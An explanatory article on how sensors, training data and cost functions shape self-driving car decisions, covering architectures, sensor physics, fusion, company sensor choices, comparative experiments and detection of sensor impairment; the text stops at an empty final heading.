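# How sensors, training data and specified objectives shape the decisions of self-driving cars

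## From sensor reading to steering command

In a self-driving car, an automated driving system (ADS) of hardware and software controls the steering, acceleration and braking. Sensors measure the surroundings, onboard computers use the measurements to plan the next few seconds of driving, and actuators move the steering and brakes to follow the plan. How the car drives depends on what its sensors detect, what its training recordings contained, and what its designers scored as good driving.

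Four companies illustrate the range of designs. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By July 2026 it sold rides in about a dozen cities, according to Reuters reporter Norihiko Shirouzu. Tesla builds its system into the cars it sells and also runs taxis in Texas. Wayve, a London company, licenses its software to carmakers. The chip maker NVIDIA supplies computers and driving models that other developers can adapt.

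### Driverless and supervised systems

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the software steers and sets the speed while a human driver watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car prompts them. Electronic Design's *Vision-Language-Action Model Opens Level 4 Frontier for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that a Level 4 car does not need a human to take over within set limits. These limits, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and times for which the car has approval. For example, a Level 4 car might be approved for one city's streets in rain but not in snow.

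In a driverless car, no human on board is responsible for the driving, while in a supervised car a human must watch and take over when needed. A car's automation level records who has that responsibility. It does not describe how the software works or how well it drives, and the same software can be used in both kinds of car. Wayve, for instance, offers one platform for everything from "hands off" Level 2 to "eyes off" Level 4, according to the funding announcement published by its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Reuters' *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026) reported that Wayve's London taxis still had a licensed operator on board when they carried their first Uber passengers in September 2026, so they began as a supervised service.

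Tesla, too, offers both driver assistance and driverless rides. Its Full Self-Driving, as owners use it, is a driver-assistance system that the company is trying to extend to full autonomy. Waymo calls that route a "false summit" in remarks that Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* interprets as aimed at Tesla. In Austin, Tesla also runs taxis with no safety driver. Since September 2026 these have included the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, according to 钛媒体's *让人类交出方向盘*, a Chinese history of Full Self-Driving.

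### A cyclist and a parked van

A car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres a second) towards a van parked at the kerb. A cyclist 30 metres ahead of the car, riding at 5 metres a second, is about to move out around the van.

Perception is the part of the ADS that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. It uses camera images, radar echoes and, on many cars, readings from lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Combining these into one estimate is called sensor fusion. Waymo's *How our cars drive* claims that its lidar reaches 300 metres and that its cameras can identify a pedestrian more than 500 metres away, so range is not a problem here, but the van hides whatever is behind it. In a traditional design, perception produces a list of objects with details such as position, size, speed and direction: a cyclist ahead, a stationary van, the kerb, the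 lane markings, an oncoming car. Some entries require judgement, because a van waiting in a queue can look much like a parked one, and the right response to each is different.

Prediction uses that list, the last few seconds of everyone's movement and the layout of the road to estimate what other road users will do next. It usually produces several possible futures, each with a probability. For example, the cyclist will probably swing out around the van, but might brake behind it. The estimate also has to account for how the car itself affects other road users, since a cyclist who hears an engine close behind may decide to wait.

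The planner chooses the car's motion for the next few seconds as a trajectory, a planned path with a speed at each point. In the Alpamayo models described by NVIDIA (2026), a trajectory is 64 points spaced a tenth of a second apart, reaching 6.4 seconds ahead. If the car in the example holds its speed, it will reach the cyclist in about 3.6 seconds. If it starts slowing now by a gentle 2 metres per second squared, it will match the cyclist's speed while still 12 metres behind. If it starts one second later, that gap shrinks to 4 metres. The car could also cross the centre line and overtake if the oncoming lane is clear. A traditional planner scores such candidates with a cost function, a formula that adds up risk, delay and discomfort, and picks the one with the lowest total.

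Control turns the chosen trajectory into commands. The Alpamayo models describe motion internally by two quantities at each instant, the acceleration *a* and the curvature *κ* (one divided by the turning radius). The position (*x*, *y*), heading *θ* and speed *v* follow from them:

dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = vκ,  dv/dt = a

A path specified by accelerations and curvatures within the car's limits cannot require the car to jump sideways, as a path of points drawn freely on a map could. In the simplest model of a car's geometry, the front wheels must turn by arctan(*Lκ*) to follow a path of curvature *κ*, where *L* is the distance between the axles. For a car with 3 metres between its axles on a curve of 50 metres' radius, the angle is about 3.4 degrees.

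The car then repeats the whole process. Wayve's model has to process tens of millions of numbers ten times a second, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. At that rate, the car follows only the first tenth of a second of each plan before a new one replaces it, so a wrong guess about the cyclist may not matter if the next few cycles correct it. Computing also takes time. In road tests of the first Alpamayo model, NVIDIA measured a delay of 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres.

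Systems also differ in how much past sensor data they use. The first Alpamayo models use four frames from each camera, covering 0.4 seconds. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of notes on an October 2025 talk by Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, lists 30 seconds of video from seven cameras at 36 frames a second. Only the longer record would still include a cyclist who has been hidden behind the van for two seconds.

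### Modular and end-to-end designs

In a modular design, each of these steps has its own program. Engineers fix the format in which one module passes its results to the next, and they can test each module alone. Waymo started with this design, using one module to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to tell when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti".

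The formats are the weak point because they omit any information they have no field for. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how a programmer on an early system might have recorded a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Suppose the equivalent entry for a cyclist holds position, speed and heading. Cyclists often glance over a shoulder before they pull out, and any driver who notices the glance slows down. The entry would have no field for the glance, so even a sophisticated planner could not use it. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that no list of variables is sufficient for good driving.

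An end-to-end model is one trained network that turns sensor data into a trajectory or, in some versions, directly into steering and acceleration. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with a target, such as what a human driver did in a recording. It then calculates gradients, which measure how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would alter the error. Because these are calculated through the whole network, back to the sensor inputs, training can strengthen whatever internal signal responds to the cyclist's glance, even if nobody has named it. Elluswamy argued along these lines in a post that *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving* reproduces, saying that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined and that human values are easier to learn from data than to write down as code.

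Mapping sensor data directly to driving commands makes the learning problem much harder. In his talk, Elluswamy said Tesla's system takes in 2 billion tokens (small units of data, here mostly patches of image) and outputs two, the next steering and the next acceleration. The camera figures in the notes alone multiply out to about 1.5 billion patches. With so much input and so little output, a network can easily learn to brake in response to something that merely happened to accompany the real cause. Such a network is also hard to inspect. Nissan plans to sell a van with Wayve's software, and its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Shirouzu that the system was the "most advanced" but that it was difficult to see how it makes decisions.

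People in this debate often confuse how many parts a system has with whether all the parts are trained together. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, uses "end-to-end" to describe only the training. A system can have separate modules and still let gradients pass between them, and most current designs do something similar.

### Current mixtures

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned parts that are trained together. A sensor fusion encoder quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data to produce explicit objects and learned descriptions of them, which could retain details such as a shoulder glance. A slower vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, interprets unusual scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a physically clear lane, and the model can signal that the car should turn round.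 The third part, the world decoder, uses both outputs to produce predictions and trajectories.

A separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and blocks any that risk a collision. Shirouzu describes Waymo's safeguard as rules in software code, but Waymo calls the layer "AI-based", so the limits may be explicit while the checking is partly learned. In the cyclist example, this layer would be the last chance to stop a bad overtaking plan before the car acted on it.

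Tesla's own account comes closest to the pure form. The summary accompanying Elluswamy's June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, describes the system as one network that uses cameras and no radar, lidar or high-definition maps (detailed stored records of lanes and kerbs). However, Tesla's *AI & Robotics* describes networks that detect objects and estimate depth, which are traditional perception tasks.

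Like Tesla, Wayve prefers a single large network. It does without high-definition maps, but designs its software to work with whatever sensors a carmaker fits. Its network also produces what Shirouzu calls a safety map of the unfolding situation and uses it to identify safe paths. Wayve's engineers argue that hand-written safety rules become unreliable in the unusual cases where they matter most. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, however, chief executive Alex Kendall accepts that more data alone will not make the network safe and that the architecture must also provide for safety.

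Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and is too large to drive a car. Developers use it in the data centre to train a smaller model that imitates it in the vehicle. Besides a trajectory, Alpamayo 2 Super can produce a written explanation and a "meta-action" such as *yield*, which a conventional planner can take as an instruction. NVIDIA's own driving software runs an end-to-end system in parallel with a "classical" safety system, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion*.

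It is still unclear whether the remaining differences matter for safety. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has by far the most driverless experience, but it gave no figures for the comparison, and Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends favour companies with its head start. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop but would not call either approach safer. The published designs give fairly good support to Understanding AI's suspicion that both camps exaggerate their differences, since Wayve and Tesla want to impress investors with a radically new approach.

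### Where people made the choices

In all of these architectures, human decisions affect how the car responds to the cyclist. People choose which sensors to fit and where, which affects how early the car can detect a front wheel emerging from behind the van. They also choose the training recordings, and a network trained on few examples of cyclists beside parked vans has little to learn from. Even a parked vehicle alone can cause a capable model to fail. *CLAP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows an end-to-end model called ReCogDrive failing to steer around a parked vehicle that blocks its way and, in another scene, planning a path into temporary roadworks. The paper attributes such failures to a mismatch between the training data and rare situations.

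If the scoring penalizes a second's delay too heavily relative to a narrow gap, the planner will squeeze past the van. An end-to-end model can learn the same preference from recordings of drivers who squeezed past. If the van blocks the lane altogether, a driverless car may need remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere while the car keeps driving itself. Designers decide when the car sends a request, how it words the question, and what it does with the answer.

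Suppose the car passes the cyclist with half a metre to spare. A bystander's video would look the same whether the perception system failed to detect the bicycle, the prediction system forecast that the cyclist would wait, the cost function was set to allow a half-metre gap, or a remote worker wrongly reported that the lane was clear. These faults need different fixes, since a better camera, for example, would not correct a badly weighted cost function.

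To tell the causes apart, engineers need some record of the steps between sensor reading and steering command. On a Waymo, they can check whether the objects the encoder produced included the cyclist. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo's written explanations to help engineers tell whether a fault lies in perception, reasoning or the generation of the action. But the network generates these explanations too, and they may not match what the car does. NVIDIA reports that extra training improved the agreement between explanation and action by 37%, so the two did not always match before.

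Drivers in Austin, Texas, must stop for a school bus that is loading children, but from the start of the 2025–26 school year the school district reported Waymo cars that had driven past. In December 2025 Waymo notified the US road safety regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The following month another Waymo passed a bus with its stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, reconstructed the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). This time the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on. The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause. A person gave the wrong answer, but Waymo's designers had built a system that could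 send that question to someone in another state and resume driving based on the reply.

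## What each sensor measures, and what a choice of sensors changes

Only the cameras on a Waymo can show whether a school bus's red lights are flashing. Lidar can measure the distance to the bus to within centimetres, but it does not detect the colour of its lights. Each kind of sensor measures a few physical quantities directly. The perception software has to infer the rest, and each inference could be wrong.

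### Cameras, lidar, radar and microphones

A camera records the direction, brightness and colour of incoming light. That is enough to read a sign or notice a cyclist's glance, but it gives no direct measure of distance. In the simplest model of a camera, an object of height *H* at distance *Z* forms an image of height

h = fH / Z

where *f* is the focal length of the lens. The image fixes only the ratio of height to distance, so a child 1.2 metres tall at 60 metres looks as big as an adult 1.8 metres tall at 90 metres. To tell them apart, software can recognise the child as a child, compare the views of two cameras, follow how the image grows as the car approaches, or work out where the feet touch the road. These methods rest on assumptions that can fail. Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road locates a pedestrian 100 metres away by the position of the feet. If braking tips the camera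 down by a tenth of a degree and the software does not correct for it, the estimate becomes 113 metres. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, adds that a camera needs light, and needs the object to stand out from its background.

If a lidar's laser pulse takes a time Δt to travel out and back, the distance to the object is cΔt/2, where *c* is the speed of light. An echo from 150 metres away arrives after one microsecond, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres. Because lidar supplies its own light, it can detect objects on moonless nights and when the car is driving into the sun, according to Waymo (2020). Its measurements become sparser with distance. Beams a tenth of a degree apart are 35 centimetres apart at 200 metres, so only a handful hit a pedestrian. Most lidars measure only position, so software must compare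 successive scans to work out speed. Raindrops and road spray also reflect laser light. Waymo says it redesigned the lidar for its sixth generation of sensors to cope better with heavy spray and to avoid distortion near highly reflective signs.

Radar does much the same with radio waves, but it also measures speed directly, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. The shift is

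Δf = 2vf / c

where *v* is the closing speed and *f* is now the radar's frequency. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 10 metres a second shifts the echo by about 5,100 hertz. Only motion along the line of sight counts, so a cyclist crossing at a right angle produces almost no shift. Radio waves pass through rain, fog and snow much better than light does.

Radar is poor at measuring shape. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna, or about 2.2 degrees for a 3.9-millimetre wave and a 10-centimetre antenna. At 100 metres, two objects at the same distance and speed blur together if they are less than about 4 metres apart, which makes it hard to tell a stopped car from a barrier beside the lane. Waymo built a higher-resolution radar, which it calls an imaging radar, partly to track objects that are stopped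 or barely moving.

Microphones can pick up sirens from round a corner. Sound from a siren to one side of the car reaches the nearer microphone first, and software can calculate the siren's direction from the delay, which is at most 1.5 milliseconds for two microphones half a metre apart. Waymo says its cars can often tell which way a siren is moving before any other sensor detects the emergency vehicle.

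### Blind spots and hidden road users

A sensor on the roof has a good view over traffic, but the roof blocks much of its view of the ground beside the car. Suppose a lidar is mounted above the middle of the car, 2 metres above the road, and the edge of the roof is 1.7 metres high and 0.9 metres to one side. The lidar's lowest line of sight past that edge reaches the ground 6 metres from the middle of the car. An animal less than half a metre tall would be hidden anywhere within 4.5 metres of the middle of the car on that side. Waymo's fifth-generation cars cover this zone with four short-range lidars around the sides and cameras that help identify what those lidars detect.

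A different viewpoint might help a car detect a cyclist behind a van, but more range would not. Waymo fits peripheral cameras that can see past a truck ahead, so the car can check whether there is room to overtake. At a blind side street, a car whose only forward camera is behind the windscreen, 2 metres back from the bumper, must push its nose 2 metres into the crossing before the camera clears the wall blocking its view.

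Hidden road users also cause problems in training. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained the driving network TransFuser in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, by having it copy an automated expert that had the simulator's full record of the scene. The expert braked for pedestrians who were out of the network's view, so the recordings contained braking with no visible cause. The researchers then limited the expert to road users within the cameras' view and made it drive more cautiously where perception would be uncertain. Trained on the new recordings, the same network scored 34.1 out of 100 on a set of 2-kilometre routes, up from 22.5. The researchers made both changes at once, so this result does not show how much of the gain came from limiting what the expert could see.

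### Detection range and safe speed

A car that detects a stationary obstacle must stop before reaching it. Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, and *a* the deceleration. The delay includes the time the software needs to confirm the obstacle and the time the brakes need to build up pressure. At 29 metres a second (65 mph), with a delay of half a second and firm braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 14.5 metres before it starts to slow and another 70 metres while slowing, about 85 metres in all. If a wet road allows only 3.5 metres per second squared, the total is about 135 metres.

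Waymo claims a range of 300 metres for its lidar, well above both figures, and says the overlapping view of its sixth-generation sensors extends up to 500 metres. These are the company's own numbers, and it does not specify the size or darkness of the object for the lidar range.

The formula also works backwards. Solving it for *v* gives the highest speed at which the car can still stop within a given detection distance:

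v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

| Distance at which the car detects the obstacle | Highest speed, dry road | Highest speed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 19 mph | 15 mph |
| 30 m | 36 mph | 29 mph |
| 60 m | 54 mph | 42 mph |
| 100 m | 71 mph | 55 mph |
| 300 m | 128 mph | 99 mph |

On city streets, short distances matter most. If someone steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, a car going faster than 19 mph will not stop in time, whatever the range of its lidar. On a freeway, late detection has worse consequences because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car travelling at 65 mph on a dry road that detects debris 60 metres ahead will still be going about 38 mph when it hits the debris.

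*WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule directly. In its simulated car, a lidar measures the clear road ahead and a controller limits speed accordingly. The controller assumes gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared and keeps a 3-metre buffer, so the car needs about 23 metres of clear road to hold its normal speed of 20 mph. Regulators can use the same relation. According to Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2026), China's draft safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars requires a forward detection distance that rises in steps with speed, and leaves the choice of sensors to the maker.

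The object itself also affects detection distance. In October 2026 Tesla extended its Austin taxi service from 10 pm to 11 pm. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the main obstacle to later hours was avoiding "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." Lambert calls this a textbook weakness of cameras that lidar and radar would handle. Lidar would remove the dependence on street lighting, but a kitten 15 centimetres tall at 40 metres would span only about two beams spaced a tenth of a degree apart. A car at 30 mph needs about 22 metres to stop on a dry road, so even those few echoes could come early enough for the car to stop.

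### Combining readings that disagree

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, which produces a list of objects, and another program matches and merges the lists. Engineers can inspect each list separately, but each detector discards weak evidence before the merging program can use it. For example, a faint shape in the camera image and two stray lidar echoes might each fall below the threshold for reporting an object, even though together they would be enough to identify one.

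Early fusion combines the sensors' readings, or features a network has extracted from them, before the system detects objects. Detectors commonly do this by converting camera and lidar data into one bird's-eye view, as *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) explains. The method depends on exact alignment, since a lidar that has twisted by half a degree relative to the camera places objects 100 metres away almost a metre to one side. Designs can mix the two approaches. The latest TransFuser merges camera and lidar features early, but a separate program turns its radar data into object-level features that go straight to the planning stage.

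When two sensors disagree about a quantity, the usual remedy is to weight each estimate by its precision:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here *x₁* and *x₂* are the two estimates and *σ₁* and *σ₂* their typical errors. If a camera system estimates 60 metres with an error of 6 metres, and lidar measures 50 metres with an error of 0.5 metres, the combined estimate is 50.07 metres. The less precise sensor barely affects the result. But the formula depends on accurate error figures. If spray produces a false lidar echo at 20 metres and the lidar error is still set to 0.5 metres, the combined estimate will be close to the false distance.

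Combining sensor readings is harder when the sensors disagree about whether anything is there. Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each miss one obstacle in 100, independently. If the car brakes whenever either reports an obstacle, it misses only one in 10,000, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both report one, it has fewer false alarms but misses almost two obstacles in 100.

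Combining data from a good sensor and a bad one can give worse results than using the good one alone. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) identifies this failure in systems that label each point of a scene with its type and the object it belongs to. Sensor faults and drifting alignment lowered leading systems' scores on the standard accuracy measure by about 5 to 16 points. A new version estimated each sensor's reliability and gave unreliable camera features less weight. Under sensor failure it lost 1.2 points, while the comparison system lost about 5. *SARFusion* (2026) similarly chooses for each object whether to rely on the camera, the lidar or both. Software can therefore manage much of the conflict between sensors, but only if it can detect which one is unreliable.

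### What the makers fit

Waymo has reduced the total number of sensors on its cars while keeping all three main types. Its fifth-generation system, on the Jaguar I-Pace, has 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to 9to5Google. The sixth generation has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, plus microphones. Waymo attributes the drop in cameras to a new 17-megapixel image sensor, because covering the surroundings takes fewer of these than of 5- or 8-megapixel sensors. How much detail the cameras record at long range depends on their lenses. For example, a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels across 60 degrees records a pedestrian 500 metres away at a height of about 13 pixels.

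Tesla has removed whole types of sensor from its cars. Its original set had eight cameras, a front radar and several ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound (Electrek, *Tesla announces it's moving away from ultrasonic sensors*, 2022). The company dropped radar from the Model 3 and Model Y in May 2021 and from the Model S and Model X in February 2022 (Nedelea, *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X*, 2022). It began phasing out the ultrasonic sensors in October 2022. Tesla's service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* also instructs technicians to unplug the radar on existing 2021 and 2022 Model S cars whose newer software no longer uses it.

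Some other carmakers are dropping lidar while others are adding it. The Chinese carmaker XPENG now relies on cameras and has repeatedly denied rumours that it will bring lidar back. Mazda is adding lidar to its CX-6e (Borrás, 2026). The American carmaker Rivian plans to add it to the R2 from late 2026, and its head of electrical hardware, Vidya Rajagopalan, gave the sensors' lower cost as one reason (Fortune, 2025). Rivian told InsideEVs that it did not plan to retrofit R2s sold before then, so some R2s will have lidar and others will not.

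### The argument over cameras alone

Musk argued against extra sensors in an August 2025 post that Electrek (2025) quotes: "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said this "sensor contention" reduced safety and that Tesla had turned off its radars for that reason. The experiments with faulty sensors give him some support, since a corrupted input can make a fused system perform worse. He also said, less convincingly, that contention was why Waymos could not drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing there since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel, and Waymo has since included freeways in its driverless service.

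Disagreement between sensors is also useful because it indicates that one of them may be wrong. If the cameras show a clear road but lidar detects an object, a car with both can slow down until it resolves the conflict. A car with only cameras could miss the same object and have no warning. Removing lidar therefore prevents such conflicts without reducing the uncertainty about what is on the road.

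Supporters of cameras also argue that people drive by sight, so a network trained on enough recorded driving should be able to learn distance and speed from images. This is plausible, since both people and networks can infer distance from images. But the comparison does not show how much training is enough, or whether matching human sight is good enough for a car that must also drive at night and in fog.

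Cost has been a strong argument for Tesla's approach. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* estimates that serving the American ride-hailing market would eventually take millions of vehicles, so a saving on each one could decide how fast a service grows. But lidar has become much cheaper. Hesai, a Chinese lidar maker, sold its units for an average of about 1,441 yuan (roughly $200) in early 2026, according to the Chinese technology site 电科技网, whereas units once cost more than 100,000 yuan. Leaving lidar out still saves enough to matter on a cheap car, and lidar also needs computing power, cleaning and calibration, but the saving is a much weaker reason to leave it off a driverless taxi.

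The argument for using several types of sensor is that they have different weaknesses. Darkness hampers cameras but not lidar, and thick fog hampers both but not radar. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* described the loss of this redundancy as the controversial part of Tesla's 2021 decision. But multiplying the sensors' failure rates overstates the benefit, because one condition can impair several sensors at once. In the earlier example, two independent systems together missed one obstacle in 10,000. If fog hid one obstacle in 1,000 from both, they would together miss at least ten times as many. Cameras and lidar together are therefore a weaker safeguard against fog than a set that includes radar.

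Evidence conflicts on how Tesla's removal of radar affected safety. Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* reports the company's claim that its camera-only cars matched or improved on the active-safety results of those with radar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American testing body, was satisfied after retesting. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* summarises a Washington Post investigation, which found that Tesla engineers had objected. Nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts described more crashes and near misses after the change. Track tests cover only a small set of manoeuvres, and the interviews give no crash rates. US regulators later opened an inquiry into how Tesla's cameras cope with poor visibility, but it does not compare cars with and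 without radar.

### Experiments that add or remove a sensor

To isolate the effect of a sensor, researchers have to change the sensor and hold the model constant. *PRIX* (2025) presents a camera-only driving model that rivals leading systems with lidar, which shows that good software can make up for a missing sensor. But because the models differ in more than their sensors, the comparison doesn't show whether the same software would have done better still with lidar.

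In tests, losing lidar harms object detection more than losing cameras. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector trained with one type of sensor missing part of the time, to prepare it for sensor failure. It kept 85.2% of its mean average precision, a standard score for finding the right objects in the right places, without cameras and 67.3% without lidar. *ModalPatch* (2026) tested detectors with half their sensor frames missing, and the failures were consistent with the physics of the sensors. The detectors missed many distant objects without camera data. Without lidar, one detector put objects in the wrong place and another missed several completely. Detection scores may exaggerate the effect on driving, though, because they penalise position errors that a planner could tolerate.

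The clearest driving test is by Nguyen and colleagues, who trained the same version of TransFuser with four sets of sensors. They repeated the training three times for each set and tested every model in CARLA, where its actions affected what happened next. The two benchmarks were Bench2Drive, with 220 routes of about 150 metres, and Longest6 v2, with 36 routes of about 2 kilometres. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction.

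| Sensors | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive routes completed without an infraction | Longest6 v2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 91.6 ± 0.7 | 79.5% | 43 ± 1 |
| Cameras and lidar | 94.7 ± 0.6 | 85.6% | 52 ± 7 |
| Cameras and radar | 94.2 ± 0.7 | 85.3% | 52 ± 1 |
| All three | 95.0 ± 0.7 | 84.3% | 54 ± 5 |

Adding lidar cut the share of short routes with a failure from 20.5% to 14.4%. Adding radar instead did nearly as well, which suggests that one direct measurement of distance or speed supplied most of the benefit. Using both made little further difference. Wider camera coverage did not clearly help either. With all three sensor types, a 140-degree front view scored 57 on the long routes, and a full 360-degree view scored 54. Replacing the image network then raised the score from 57 to 62, so software mattered too.

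Sahu and colleagues found a smaller effect in simulated roadworks. Over 211 routes, their model scored 63.0 with a camera alone and 64.4 with lidar added. Lidar raised the score in clear weather (65.8 to 68.0) and storms (59.0 to 61.6) but not in fog (64.1 to 63.7), and collisions rose from 45 to 47. Both versions used a separate lidar to control speed, so even the "camera" car could brake for obstacles that its camera system missed. The experiment therefore tested only whether lidar improved the choice of path. On real recordings, lidar raised the score for detecting roadwork boundaries from 0.509 to 0.549 out of 1, but planned paths were equally accurate with or without it.

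Whether lidar helps can depend on how a model takes in the data. In *MOJITO*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested one design on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans against real recordings for safety, progress and comfort. With cameras alone, the design scored 86.8. Adding lidar as small clusters of neighbouring points lowered the score to 86.1. Dividing the lidar data into vertical columns over the ground raised it to 88.9 when information could flow both ways between the sensor data and the developing plan, but lowered it to 85.7 when information could flow only towards the plan. Cheng and colleagues give no spread across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

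On balance, adding lidar or radar improved driving in these experiments, by a margin that varied with the task and the software. The experiments do not test Tesla's claim about data, because the TransFuser models learned from 73 hours of simulated driving, and a camera-only model with vastly more video might close the gap. Simulated lidar data is also cleaner than data from a real unit behind a dirty cover. Comparing the companies' crash rates would not isolate the effect of the sensors either, because the companies' software and operating conditions also differ. A better test would train one large model on the same real recordings with and without each sensor. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a dataset with cameras, lidar and radar that makes such comparisons possible, but none of the models it evaluates uses the full set of sensors.

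## How a car detects that its sensors are impaired

Sun, fog or spray will sometimes leave any self-driving car with less information than its planner was designed for. The car then has to estimate how much information it has lost, and slow down, warn its driver or stop before it reaches something it failed to detect.

### What weather and dirt do to each sensor

Fog removes contrast from a camera image. Its droplets scatter an object's light away from the camera and scatter other light towards it, so a distant car fades into the surrounding grey. The contrast at distance *x* is

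C = C₀ e^(−βx)

where *C₀* is the contrast close up and *β* grows with the density of the fog. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which makes *β* about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast.

Lidar can lose even more range, because its light crosses the fog twice. The fog multiplies the strength of an echo from distance *R* by e^(−2βR), on top of the normal weakening with distance. If this fog scatters infrared light about as strongly as visible light, a lidar that can just detect an object at 300 metres in clear air will detect it at only about 56 metres. On a wet road, a car with that range could safely drive at about 40 mph. Droplets near the car also return echoes, and the software can misclassify a dense cloud of dust as a solid surface.

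Fog barely affects radar, whose wavelength is several hundred times the width of a typical fog droplet. Raindrops are much larger and interfere more. Rain falling at 25 millimetres an hour weakens a 77-gigahertz signal by roughly 11 decibels per kilometre, enough to cut a radar's range from 200 metres to about 160. Wet snow or ice packed over the antenna can block most of the signal. Metal barriers and tunnel walls also produce false echoes in any weather.

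Low sun mainly impairs cameras. Pixels pointing at the sun reach their maximum reading and record no detail. Light scattering inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen spreads a bright veil over the rest of the image. A pedestrian half as bright as the background has a 50% contrast with it, but a veil four times as bright as the background reduces that to 10%. Sunlight also adds noise to a lidar's detector and shortens its range somewhat.

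A small spot of dirt can hide a large area. A 3-millimetre spot of mud on glass 2 centimetres in front of a small lens blocks or blurs a region 15 metres wide at a distance of 100 metres.

These losses do not translate directly into worse driving. In Sahu and colleagues' simulated roadworks, storms harmed driving more than fog did, with or without lidar. But simulated weather is only an approximation, and a real storm also leaves water on the lens.

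### Signals, threshold and response

Degradation detection software checks whether the sensors still work well enough, starting with the data they produce. In a camera image, it can measure contrast and sharpness and count pixels stuck at their maximum. It can also look for patches that stay the same while the car moves, because mud on the lens stays in the same part of the image as the scene changes. Fog shows up in lidar data as more echoes from the first few metres and fewer from the road beyond.

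Disagreement between different types of sensor is another sign of impairment. A camera-only car can compare overlapping cameras, but fog affects them all, so it may be more useful to check whether a vehicle the car was following has disappeared from view without leaving the lane.

Engineers can also measure a model's uncertainty by training several networks separately and comparing their answers. If *K* networks give probabilities *p₁* to *p_K* that a vehicle is ahead, and their average is *p̄*, the spread is

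u = √[ (1/K) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² ]

If four networks process the same image and output 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.30, a sign that the image is hard to interpret. Outputs of 0.97, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.97 have a standard deviation of less than 0.01.

The software then combines these signals into a score and compares it with a threshold. It may require the score to stay above the threshold for several frames so that one sweep of a wiper does not trigger a response.

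The mildest responses to an impaired sensor are to clean it and to slow down until the car can stop within the distance it can still detect. Tesla claims that version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) controls speed more naturally in bad weather, according to the November 2026 announcement carried in *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (纯电星球News, 2026). A supervised car can also warn its driver. The last resort is to stop, which can also be dangerous. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two American crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance switched on. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so it is unclear whether poor visibility contributed to them.

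### False alarms and late warnings

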